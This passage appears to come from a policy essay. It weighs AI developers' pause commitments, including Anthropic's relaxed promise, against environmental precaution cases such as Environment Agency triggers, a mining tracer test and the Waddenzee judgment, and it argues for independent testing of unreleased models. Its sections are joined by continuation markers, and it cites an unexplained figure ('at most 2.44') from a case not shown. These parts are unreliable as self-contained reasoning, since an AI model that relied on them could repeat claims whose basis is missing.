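A serious argument for the change is that if a rival would build an equally dangerous model three months later, a pause by one company may delay the danger by only three months and leave the less careful company in front. But under the change, whether Anthropic stops depends partly on how fast others are moving, which doesn't affect how dangerous its own model is. The promise to stop is also weakest in a close race, when every developer is most tempted to take risks and people would most want to rely on it.

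The Environment Agency also revised its triggers, so a revision alone isn't evidence of bad faith. The agency changed its dates after reviewing evidence about the estuary and its own lead times, on a schedule it had announced in advance. Anthropic relaxed a promise that had become hard to keep. Outsiders could more easily tell whether a developer was learning or backsliding if developers wrote down beforehand which findings would justify a looser trigger, and if someone else had to approve the change. A joint commitment would also answer the argument about rivals, because each company would have to pause only if the others did.

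### Who should pay for missing evidence?

Someone has to pay for the studies and monitoring. Suppose a tracer test at the waste pond would cost $200,000. If the mining company can legally go ahead without the test, it has little reason to pay for one that could only delay or stop the project. The town's 5,000 households could pay $40 each, but each would benefit just as much if the others paid. The test may therefore never happen, even if it would be worth far more than $200,000 to everyone together.

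One solution is to delay the project until the evidence exists, as the *Waddenzee* judgment requires near protected sites. The company usually has the best access to the site and the design, and since it expects to profit, it can pay for the study as part of the project.

Opponents can then ask for one study after another at the company's expense, so they should have to say which result would change the decision. Nobody should have to pay more for a study than it could be worth. In the official's case that is at most 2.44, and often much less. The old American rule set a rough version of this limit by excusing agencies from research whose cost was "exorbitant".

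A company that pays for a study may also choose researchers who are likely to reassure everyone. It would be better if the company paid but a regulator or another independent body chose the researchers, who would have to publish their results whatever they found. This matters even more for AI, because outsiders can't properly test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. A developer that wants to release a model because there is no evidence that it is dangerous should pay for the tests, give the testers access and let them decide what to look for.
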